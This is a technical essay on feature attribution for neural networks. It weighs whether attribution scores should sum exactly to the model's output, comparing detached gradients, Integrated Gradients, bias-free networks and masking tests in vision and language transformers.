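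The large errors of Ali and colleagues' method contrast with their own plots, where its sums deviated only mildly from the outputs. They attributed those deviations to biases, which their method leaves out. A partial correction can be worse than none because ordinary normalisation layers shrink the sum to almost nothing, including any errors from later layers. Holding the denominators constant prevents this shrinking, so those errors remain in the sum. EVA2-S also contains gated products, which the method doesn't correct, so the scores can double at each one.

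The biases probably matter too. DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution forwards through the network, had an average error of 199.1 when Mehri and colleagues ran it without its bias terms. The repaired method had an error of 0.0 with bias scores included. Without them, the sum of its gradient-times-input scores would differ from the logit by the bias share, which the table doesn't report.

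### Why Integrated Gradients missed

The Integrated Gradients attributions did not sum to the change in the model's output because software approximates the method's integral with a finite number of steps. Mehri and colleagues used 50 steps, and they prove that for LayerNorm with a zero baseline, the sum over any fixed number of steps goes to zero as the constant ε does.

The reason is that nearly all of the change takes place right next to the baseline. If we scale an input with variance 1 by α, the output of LayerNorm is proportional to

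α / √(ε + α²).

With ε = 10⁻⁵, this rises from 0 at the baseline to 0.69 at α = 0.003 and 0.99 at α = 0.02, then stays almost flat up to the input. The first of 50 equal steps evaluates the gradient at α = 0.02, after most of the rise, so the 50 gradients average about 0.03, although the true change is 1.

More steps would help, since the exact integral is still correct for any positive ε. In this example, 5,000 steps would give about 0.97 but take a hundred times as much computation. Mehri and colleagues' proof concerns a single LayerNorm. In a whole transformer, biases and position embeddings can keep the input of a normalisation layer away from zero even when the image is all zeros, which would make the rise less abrupt. Even so, the average error of 6.2 shows that 50 steps were too few or too badly placed.

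### Rebuilding a language model's output

Golden repeated the test with detached gradients on the six language models. This time the sums matched the output vectors almost exactly. The standard deviation of the error, divided by that of the output, was around 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. Golden also applied the method to Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2, and to a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

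No bias terms are needed here because the linear layers have none. The remaining errors are about what rounding would produce. Since the identity follows from algebra, a correct implementation must give this result for every sentence. The match therefore confirms the code but does not show whether the scores are useful. Mehri and colleagues likewise describe their completeness error as just a sanity check.

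Golden then found that in Llama 3.2 3B, a few directions account for most of the effect of each token's matrix, which has 3,072 rows and columns. For the sentence about the bridge, the strongest output directions corresponded to possible next words such as "most" and "one". The strongest input directions corresponded to variants of words in the sentence, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to some words with no clear connection to it.

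### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Another approach is to change the network so that the denominator really is constant. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for the smallest version of GPT-2. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

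They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. Replacing all the layers at once broke the model beyond repair, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement. This took 300 to 800 training steps in total. The modified models' loss on held-out web text was 0.014 to 0.067 higher than that of models that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. The largest modified model also became extremely overconfident on a few sequences from another dataset, which raised its average loss there from about 2.4 to 130.

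The modified models still have biases, GELUs and softmax attention, so their ordinary gradient-times-input scores don't sum to the output. Here they mainly serve to test what happens when researchers treat a varying denominator as constant.

Baroni and colleagues ran that test on the last LayerNorm of the smallest GPT-2. This layer's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, including each attention head. If the denominator is held constant, each head makes a separate contribution to the logit. They compared this contribution with the actual change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output and recomputed the denominator. Over 1,000 text sequences, the average difference was 49% of the average size of the actual change, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. The difference was exactly zero in the model without LayerNorm.

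With the denominator held constant, the contributions of all components and biases sum exactly to the logit in the original model too. A head's contribution can still be a poor estimate of the effect of removing it. The test covers only attention heads and one normalisation layer, so the 49% doesn't apply to the scores of input tokens.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another input, by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two values. Removing LayerNorm did not significantly improve these estimates, a result that Baroni and colleagues note goes against expectations in the literature. It suggests that the model's other nonlinear parts cause much of the error in the estimates.

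### Objections to detached gradients

A detached gradient differs from the derivative of the network's output. In the skip-connection example, a small increase in x₂ lowers the output because it enlarges the denominator. The true derivative with respect to x₂ is −1.36, but the detached one is 0. The next table compares both sets of scores with the fall in output when one feature is set to zero and the denominator is recomputed.

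| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient-times-input | 8.43 | −5.43 | 3.00 |
| Detached gradient-times-input | 11.49 | 0 | 11.49 |
| Fall in output when the feature becomes zero | 11.49 | −5.66 | 5.83 |

The detached score is exact for x₁ and misses the effect of x₂ entirely. The ordinary score is close for x₂ and too low for x₁. The detached scores sum to the output, unlike the ordinary scores and the effects of removing the features one at a time.

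Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization*, derive exactly what detaching adds to a gradient. They study attention heads that divide each query q by its root mean square before comparing it with the keys, the vectors computed from the tokens it can attend to. Let q̂ be the normalised query and δ the gradient of the training loss with respect to q̂. The detached gradient at q is then the ordinary gradient plus

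(q̂·δ / |q|²) q.

Normalisation discards the query's length, so the ordinary gradient's dot product with q is zero. The added term's dot product with q is q̂·δ, the sum of the scores just after the normalisation. The added term therefore restores the sum, but it represents an effect that the network doesn't have, in which a longer query could change the attention weights.

This term also affects training. In the paper's experiment on a language model with 17.65 million parameters, detaching the query denominators raised the test loss by 0.060 nats per token compared with the full gradient, or about 6% in perplexity, across six random seeds. All queries come from one shared matrix, so a term that would only change the length of one query also changes the direction of other tokens' queries. When the model had a learnable scale after the normalisation, the gap fell to 0.003, with an interval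 that includes zero. These results agree with Xu and colleagues' earlier experiments on LayerNorm. However, a gradient that is worse for training could still be good for attribution.

The second problem is that the linear map is exact at only one input, whereas the gradient of a ReLU network is constant throughout a linear region. Golden acknowledges that the detached matrices can be extremely different a short distance from the input, because the attention weights, gates and denominators all change.

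Recomputing the denominator can also change the outcome of an intervention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) set four selected entries to zero in the input vectors of certain attention layers. In a model with 340 million parameters, this reduced the average score on four tasks from 28.9% to 4.5% when the denominators were recomputed, but only to 15.2% when they were frozen at their old values. In a larger model, freezing increased the measured damage on some tasks and reduced it on others, so there is no simple correction for the effect of recomputing.

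A third objection is that, with attention weights held constant, a token gets credit for the information a head copies from it, but not for influencing where the head attends. If the word "capital" makes a head attend to "Paris", credit for the head's contribution goes to "Paris" alone. Ali and colleagues state that the sequence supplying the queries gets a score of zero through the head. Those tokens can still get credit through other paths, such as skip connections.

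### Giving credit for attention

According to *Playing the network backward*, Ali and colleagues' method and the 2026 method DAVE use only the value path, while AttnLRP also passes scores through the softmax and the match between queries and keys. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) reports that AttnLRP gives half of a head's score to the values and half to the attention weights, then divides whatever reaches that match equally between queries and keys. These shares are the same for every input because they come from the rule for products, not from measuring how much the choice of tokens mattered.

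*DeltaTrace* (2026) instead compares two runs of the network and finds an exact expression for the change in the attention weights. Let p₀ and p₁ be a token's weight in the two runs. The method replaces the derivative with a slope based on the logarithmic mean,

ℓ = (p₁ − p₀) / (log p₁ − log p₀).

If a token's match score changes by Δz, its weight ℓ changes by ℓ times the difference Δz minus the ℓ-weighted average of all the tokens' score changes.

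For two tokens whose match scores rise from 0 and 0 to 2 and 1, the first token's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.731. The ℓ values are 0.608 and 0.373, so the average change in match score, weighted by ℓ, is 1.620. The formula gives 0.608 × (2 − 1.620) = 0.231, which matches the actual change. Using the ordinary derivative at the second run would give 0.197. Match scores can therefore receive credit while the attributions still add up correctly, but the explanation now depends on a second input, as it does with Integrated Gradients.

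### The defence of detached gradients

Supporters of detached gradients reply that the true derivative is the wrong quantity for attribution. Ali and colleagues argue that it reflects the function only locally and so does not identify what each feature contributed. With normalisation, for example, the attributions computed from it can sum to zero over the features that produced a large output. Mehri and colleagues add that ordinary gradients overemphasise parts of the network that are sensitive to small changes, and that they result in negative scores for denominators, which Mehri and colleagues consider counterproductive. On this view, a detached gradient describes how the network assembled its output, given the attention weights and scales it used.

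Golden answers the complaint about locality by arguing that a language model only receives embeddings of actual tokens, so nobody needs to know what it would do with a vector slightly different from the embedding of "bridge". This is a fair point against insisting on the derivative, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know what would happen with a different word. The new word changes the factors that were held constant, so the old matrices no longer give the output.

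Golden did apply the matrices to other inputs in a few pilot examples. In one, Golden mixed the matrix for "The Golden Gate" into a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B, and the model continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrix evidently retained something about the original phrase, but this doesn't show that it approximates the model's normal behaviour on the new one.

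Anyone defending this approach also has to justify which factors are held constant, because detaching can make almost any attribution exact. For any nonzero x₁, we can write the output as x₁ · [f(x)/x₁] and hold the bracket constant, which attributes the entire output to x₁ and zero to every other feature. Holding attention weights and denominators constant is much more natural, since it follows how the network combines its vectors, but the exact sum can't be the reason to prefer it.

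Defenders therefore also cite tests of the individual scores. Ali et al. and Mehri et al. report better results in tests that remove features from the input. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared methods for finding the internal components that a language model relies on. Ordinary gradient-times-input scored 0.14 on each of four arithmetic tasks, while AttnLRP scored between 0.72 and 1.19. The two scored about the same on four subject–verb agreement tasks. Integrated Gradients, which holds nothing constant, matched AttnLRP on both kinds of task. The failure on arithmetic therefore comes from using the ordinary gradient at a single input, and it can be fixed without detaching.

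## Whether an exact sum makes a better explanation

The argument for completeness is that if the scores are shares of an output, they should add up to it, so the insurance customer with $300 unexplained is right to complain. The objection is that we learn little about the individual scores from a correct total, since anyone can reach it by adding the shortfall to an arbitrary feature.

### Adding one function to every logit

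The user has no such freedom with gradient-times-input, but the method can still give very different scores for two networks that make identical predictions. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If that function is linear, a few extra neurons can compute it exactly without adding biases.

The two-class version of the worked example has logits of 7 and 5 at x = (2, 1). The table shows how the two features' scores change when we add −4x₁ + 8x₂ to both logits.

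| | First class | Second class | Difference between the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 8 and −1, sum 7 | 4 and 1, sum 5 | 4 and −2, sum 2 |
| Altered network | 0 and 7, sum 7 | −4 and 9, sum 5 | 4 and −2, sum 2 |

The added function happens to be zero at this input, so even the logits are the same. But the first class's logit now comes entirely from the second feature, which previously had a negative score. Adding other linear functions could give the nonzero features any scores we like for one class, and those scores would still sum exactly to that class's logit.

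Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make the same point for arbitrary functions and conclude that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19 with Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the gradients at a late convolutional layer. After an alteration that left the probabilities unchanged, the heatmap for a soccer ball's logit highlighted the upper left corner, while the heatmap for the ball's probability stayed the same.

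These networks were altered on purpose, but training can have a milder effect of the same kind. For example, Böhle and colleagues' bias-free classifiers used the edges of the image to raise every logit.

This is a problem with explaining single logits. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids it and keeps the sum exact, as the last column of the table shows. Explaining a logit minus the average over all classes does the same.

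Even these scores can mislead. In the example, the first feature scores 4 for the difference between the logits, which suggests that it favours the first class. Yet setting it to zero raises the difference from 2 to 4, because the third hidden neuron switches on. The score correctly describes the linear function that applies at (2, 1), but that function no longer applies once the feature is set to zero.

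### Features with the value zero

Gradient-times-input always gives a feature with the value zero a score of zero, which can also mislead. Suppose a bias-free network computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₂ is 1 if a patient has a symptom and 0 otherwise. For a patient with x₁ = 1 and no symptom, the output is 1 and the scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If the patient had the symptom, the output would be 0. The absence of the symptom is therefore as necessary for the output of 1 as the value of x₁, but x₂ gets a score of 0.

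If the scores measure change from a baseline of zeros, the explanation depends on how the data is coded. A defender can consistently say that a feature equal to its baseline value hasn't changed. But if the record had a separate entry for "no symptom", with the value 1, that entry could receive a nonzero score.

### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) argue that completeness can do harm. They consider a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether to raise or lower a number on the application. The user sees only the attribution and must choose between two possible behaviours of the network.

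They measure success by sensitivity and specificity, which here are the worst-case probabilities of a correct answer under each of the two behaviours. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, and always giving the same answer gives 1 for one and 0 for the other. Either way they add up to 1. The theorem states that with any complete and linear attribution, under two assumptions,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

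so the user can't be sure of doing better than by guessing. Completeness here is the version with a baseline. An attribution is linear in their sense if, whenever the network is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires the feature's score to be f(x) − f(0), regardless of how the function behaves in between. The functions x and 3x − 4ReLU(x − 1) are both 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2, so both get a score of 2 at x = 2, even though the first is rising there and the second is falling. Gradient-times-input gives the first function a score of 2 and the second a score of −2. The second score differs from the output by 4, but its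 sign correctly shows that the function is falling.

The first assumption is that the baseline isn't confined to the small range of values the user asks about. The second is that the class of possible networks includes every function that shows the behaviour in question within that range, whatever values the other features take, and continues outside it as any two linear pieces. ReLU networks with biases can represent all of these functions if the networks are large enough and the behaviour is piecewise linear.

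Bias-free ReLU networks don't meet the second assumption. Suppose the output depends only on x₁ whenever x₁ is between 1.9 and 2.1. Any input with x₁ = 4 is twice an input with x₁ = 2, so its output must be twice as large. The behaviour near 2 therefore determines the output for every positive x₁. The function 3x − 4ReLU(x − 1) in the example above needs a bias for the same reason.

The theorem therefore doesn't apply to bias-free networks, and for small changes its conclusion is wrong for most inputs to them. With a zero baseline, a feature's Integrated Gradients score is its value times the derivative, so for a positive feature the sign of the score shows whether a small enough increase in the feature raises or lowers the output. The exception is again a feature with the value zero. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient can answer such questions.

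A score can still fail to predict the effect of a larger change. In the bias-free worked example, the second feature has a score of −1 at (2, 1). Raising the feature from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 7 to 6, but raising it to 3 increases the output to 12.

For networks with biases, the theorem strengthens Srinivas and Fleuret's result that no attribution with one number per feature can be both complete and constant within each linear region. The theorem implies that a complete and linear attribution can't even come close to being constant there.

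A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attributions fail on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the direction and size of the effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The comparison didn't include gradient-times-input.

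They advise defining the question and then testing the network directly by changing the input and running it again. This can take many runs. In one of their examples, with a ten-pixel watermark and a network whose output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a dependence on the watermark more than 90% of the time.

### Masking tests

Most experiments on attributions involve hiding features in order of their scores and observing how the prediction changes. If the scores rank the features well, hiding the highest-ranked features first should degrade the prediction quickly, while hiding the lowest-ranked first should have little effect until many are hidden.

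The main weakness of pixel-removal tests is that a picture with holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail because of the holes themselves and not because it needed the missing pixels. When Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out the highest-ranked pixels for a VGG-16, several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking. Grabska-Barwińska found that removing about 4% of the image signal changed the predicted class whichever attribution map she used to choose the pixels.

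Researchers have tried several remedies. Srinivas and Fleuret remove the lowest-ranked pixels instead. Hesse and colleagues replace pixels with a heavily blurred copy of the image. Grabska-Barwińska removes pixels until the predicted class changes, then repeats the test with the same method's map for a different image. The second map has similar patterns but the wrong content, so the difference between the two results measures how much the content matters.

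Another remedy is to hide the highest-ranked pixels throughout the training set and train a new network. If accuracy falls sharply, the pixels contained information that the new network couldn't find elsewhere in the images. Images with hidden pixels now resemble the network's training data, but the network may learn to use the positions of the hidden pixels, or rely on features that the original network ignored. The result then reflects the dataset more than the network that the attribution was supposed to explain.

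The test's result also depends on which output it records. In the two-class example, setting the first feature to zero lowers the first class's logit from 7 to 6 in the original network and raises it from 7 to 14 in the altered one, but that class's probability rises from 0.88 to 0.98 in both. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend recording probabilities or accuracy in these tests.

Another of their results casts doubt on the tests more generally. They trained several versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, some with an added penalty meant to improve their gradients. In a masking test on the ordinary version, gradients from two of the penalised versions did better than its own. A ranking can evidently do well by identifying pixels that matter in pictures generally, even if it doesn't accurately describe the network being tested.

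Masking tests can't show whether completeness itself makes an explanation better, because they use only the order of the scores, and sometimes their signs. Multiplying all the scores for an image by the same positive number can make them sum exactly to the output, but it can't change the test result. If one attribution beats another, it must be because it ranks the features differently. Whatever improved the ranking may also have made the sum exact, but the exact sum can't have caused the better result.

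### Removing biases or scoring them

Srinivas and Fleuret compared their FullGrad map, which includes the bias scores, with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. When they blacked out the pixels each method ranked lowest in ImageNet photographs, the output of a VGG-16 changed least with FullGrad's ranking. When they removed the pixels each method ranked highest in CIFAR-100 images and retrained a smaller VGG, accuracy fell most with FullGrad's ranking.

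These results don't directly support complete decompositions, because the map tested uses absolute values and rescaling and so doesn't sum to the output. A version that only resizes the component maps stays much closer to the exact decomposition, and it did worse on both tests. It did better on a task that depends on signs, which was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels.

Grabska-Barwińska attributes FullGrad's success to combining many layers. In VGG-16, she replaced the bias scores with each hidden layer's activation scores, which gave better maps at every layer. Adding up the maps of just the top three layers beat her version of FullGrad, and including the gradient-times-input map of the pixels made the result worse. Her combined maps don't sum to the output.

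Her ResNet-50 provides the most direct test of completeness, because she compared its maps before and after removing its biases. With the biases, large regions of the maps had the wrong sign. Removing them made every layer's scores sum to the logit, and the signed maps became more accurate in most hidden layers.

Removing the biases didn't improve the best maps, which came from the top two layers. With or without biases, she could remove about 10% more of the image signal when ranking by these maps than when ranking by a map from a different image. The figure for plain gradients was about 2%. Removing the biases also made little difference at the pixels, where the scores are ordinary gradient-times-input. Their sum became exact, but the median change in the quality of the unsigned map was zero. She concludes that completeness isn't essential for interpretability.

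She compared two different networks, so the better signs in the hidden layers may come from the retrained weights rather than from the exact sum. Without biases, the signs of those weights are more constrained.

Hesse and colleagues measured masking scores for their AlexNets with and without biases. The first test in the table hides all pixels with negative attributions, then the positive ones from smallest to largest, and records the logit. The second does the reverse. The last two tests hide pixels in order of absolute attribution and record accuracy, the third from smallest to largest and the fourth from largest to smallest.

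| Network and method | Keep positive (higher is better) | Keep negative (lower is better) | Keep largest (higher is better) | Remove largest (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biases, Integrated Gradients | 7.57 | 1.67 | 25.22 | 11.12 |
| Biases, plain gradient | 3.62 | 3.88 | 20.78 | 11.82 |
| Biases, random scores | 3.68 | 3.68 | 14.12 | 14.10 |
| No biases, Integrated Gradients | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.79 | 11.68 |
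| No biases, gradient-times-input | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.83 | 11.68 |
| No biases, plain gradient | 3.87 | 4.34 | 19.75 | 11.25 |
| No biases, random scores | 3.81 | 3.81 | 13.52 | 13.50 |

On the bias-free network, gradient-times-input matches Integrated Gradients, as the theory requires, using one gradient evaluation instead of 128. The table has no entry for gradient-times-input on the network with biases, so it can't show whether making the sum exact improved the ranking.

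Plain gradients do about as well as random scores on the first two tests. Hesse and colleagues attribute this to properties that plain gradients lack, including completeness. A simpler explanation is that these tests depend on signs. After preprocessing, dark pixels have negative values, so a positive gradient there means a negative contribution. Multiplying by the input corrects the sign whether or not completeness holds. On the last test, where signs don't matter, the plain gradient does slightly better than gradient-times-input.

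### Scores as a training penalty

Another way to judge an attribution is by how useful it is in training. Attribution priors, the training penalties mentioned earlier, should work better if the scores describe the network more accurately.

Hesse and colleagues tested this on the ten-year survival predictions described earlier, with 100 people in each of the 200 samples. Their penalty pushes the network to concentrate its scores on a few attributes. They measured the ROC-AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen person who died.

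Gradient-times-input on the bias-free network gave the best average result among the methods that need one gradient evaluation. The others were the plain gradient, the gradient of the logarithm of the output, and Expected Gradients with one baseline. Expected Gradients needed about 32 baselines to match this result and was slightly better with more.

This test avoids masked inputs, and averaging over 200 samples makes the comparison fairly reliable. But it does not include gradient-times-input on a network with biases. The plain gradient lacks both the winning method's multiplication by the input and its exact sum. The experiment supports bias-free networks as a way to train with attribution priors using little compute, but it does not show which of their properties is responsible for the result.

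### Repaired gradients in transformers

The largest improvements come from transformers. Ali and colleagues tested their detached gradients by adding features to an input in order of relevance and tracking the network's response. A good ranking should restore the prediction early. On the SST-2 film reviews, ordinary gradient-times-input had an activation score of 0.847, and the detached version had 0.908.

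Mehri and colleagues tested seven vision transformers by hiding image patches in order, from highest-ranked to lowest. They measured deletion accuracy, which is higher when the prediction deteriorates faster. Repairing gradient-times-input raised average deletion accuracy from 30.7 to 45.1, compared with 25.4 for random scores. On a smaller transformer, however, the average over four datasets rose only from 37.0 to 38.1, and the score on one of them, a set of medical X-rays, fell from 25.5 to 21.6.

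The next table sets deletion accuracy beside the errors in the sum reported earlier, both averaged over the seven transformers.

| Method | Error in the sum | Deletion accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 6.2 | 32.1 |
| Gradient-times-input | 8.3 | 30.7 |
| AttnLRP | 13.6 | 44.9 |
| DecompX | 199.1 | 42.0 |
| Ali and colleagues | 216.1 | 39.8 |

The two methods with the smallest errors have the lowest deletion accuracy. With only five methods, this is no reason to think a worse sum helps, but it shows that a method's sum can be far from the output even when the method ranks the patches comparatively well.

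Mehri and colleagues tested which repairs matter with an ablation on one of the transformers, EVA2-S. They started with a repaired version of FullGrad+, which adds the gradient-times-input maps of every layer to the maps of the bias scores, and left out one or more parts at a time.

| Version | Deletion accuracy |
|---|---|
| All repairs | 71.7 |
| Without the activation repair | 71.6 |
| Without the bias terms | 71.5 |
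| Without the repair for gated products | 67.0 |
| Without the attention repair | 65.2 |
| Without the attention and LayerNorm repairs | 61.2 |
| Without the LayerNorm repair | 49.9 |
| No repairs | 48.0 |

Leaving out either the bias terms or the LayerNorm repair makes the underlying decomposition incomplete, but performance drops by only 0.2 points without the bias terms and by 21.8 points without the repair. Mehri and colleagues therefore say that users can omit the bias terms without severe consequences, although completeness requires them. Even the full version's scores don't sum to the output, because the method adds up scores from many layers, and each layer's scores already account for much or all of the output.

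The repairs also interact. With LayerNorm unrepaired, repairing attention lowers the score from 61.2 to 49.9, so preserving the sum in more components does not always improve the ranking.

The LayerNorm repair changes the direction of the gradient as well as the sum. In the earlier skip-connection example, it changes the scores from 8.43 and −5.43 to 11.49 and 0, which multiplying both by a common factor could not do. Since a common factor doesn't affect masking tests, the change in direction must account for all of the improvement in the masking results.

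Supporters of the repairs could accept this and still defend completeness. In their view, the derivative of the denominator both distorts the ranking and makes the sum collapse, so a collapsed sum is a sign of the fault. This is plausible for LayerNorm, where the two problems have the same source, but less plausible for biases, which can account for a large part of the output while the ranking stays almost the same.

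A test without masked images supports the same conclusion. Mehri and colleagues compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in the photographs. Ordinary gradient-times-input scored 39.9, hardly better than the 38.3 for random scores, and the repaired version scored 54.8. This test relies on the assumption that the network uses the object, but part of the purpose of an explanation is to show whether it does.

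### The residual as a check

The best argument for completeness may be that it helps locate errors. Ali and colleagues treat it as an axiom, but they also use it as a diagnostic. They compared the sum of the scores before and after each component of a transformer and found that completeness fails at attention heads and LayerNorm. A masking test could show that something was wrong, but not which component was responsible.

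A known residual is useful even when nobody corrects it. In the saturated example 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the score of 0 suggests that the feature is irrelevant, but the residual is as large as the output, which shows that the score accounts for none of it. Computing the residual takes almost no extra work, since the user already has the output and the gradient. In the image denoisers described earlier, the residual also grew sharply at noise levels where the networks began to fail, so it can indicate when a network is operating outside its training range.

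A small residual is much less informative. Contributions from biases can cancel, and in a correctly implemented bias-free network the residual is zero for every input, so it can't help a user decide which scores to trust. Both versions of the two-class network have zero residual, yet the scores for the first class are 8 and −1 in one version and 0 and 7 in the other.
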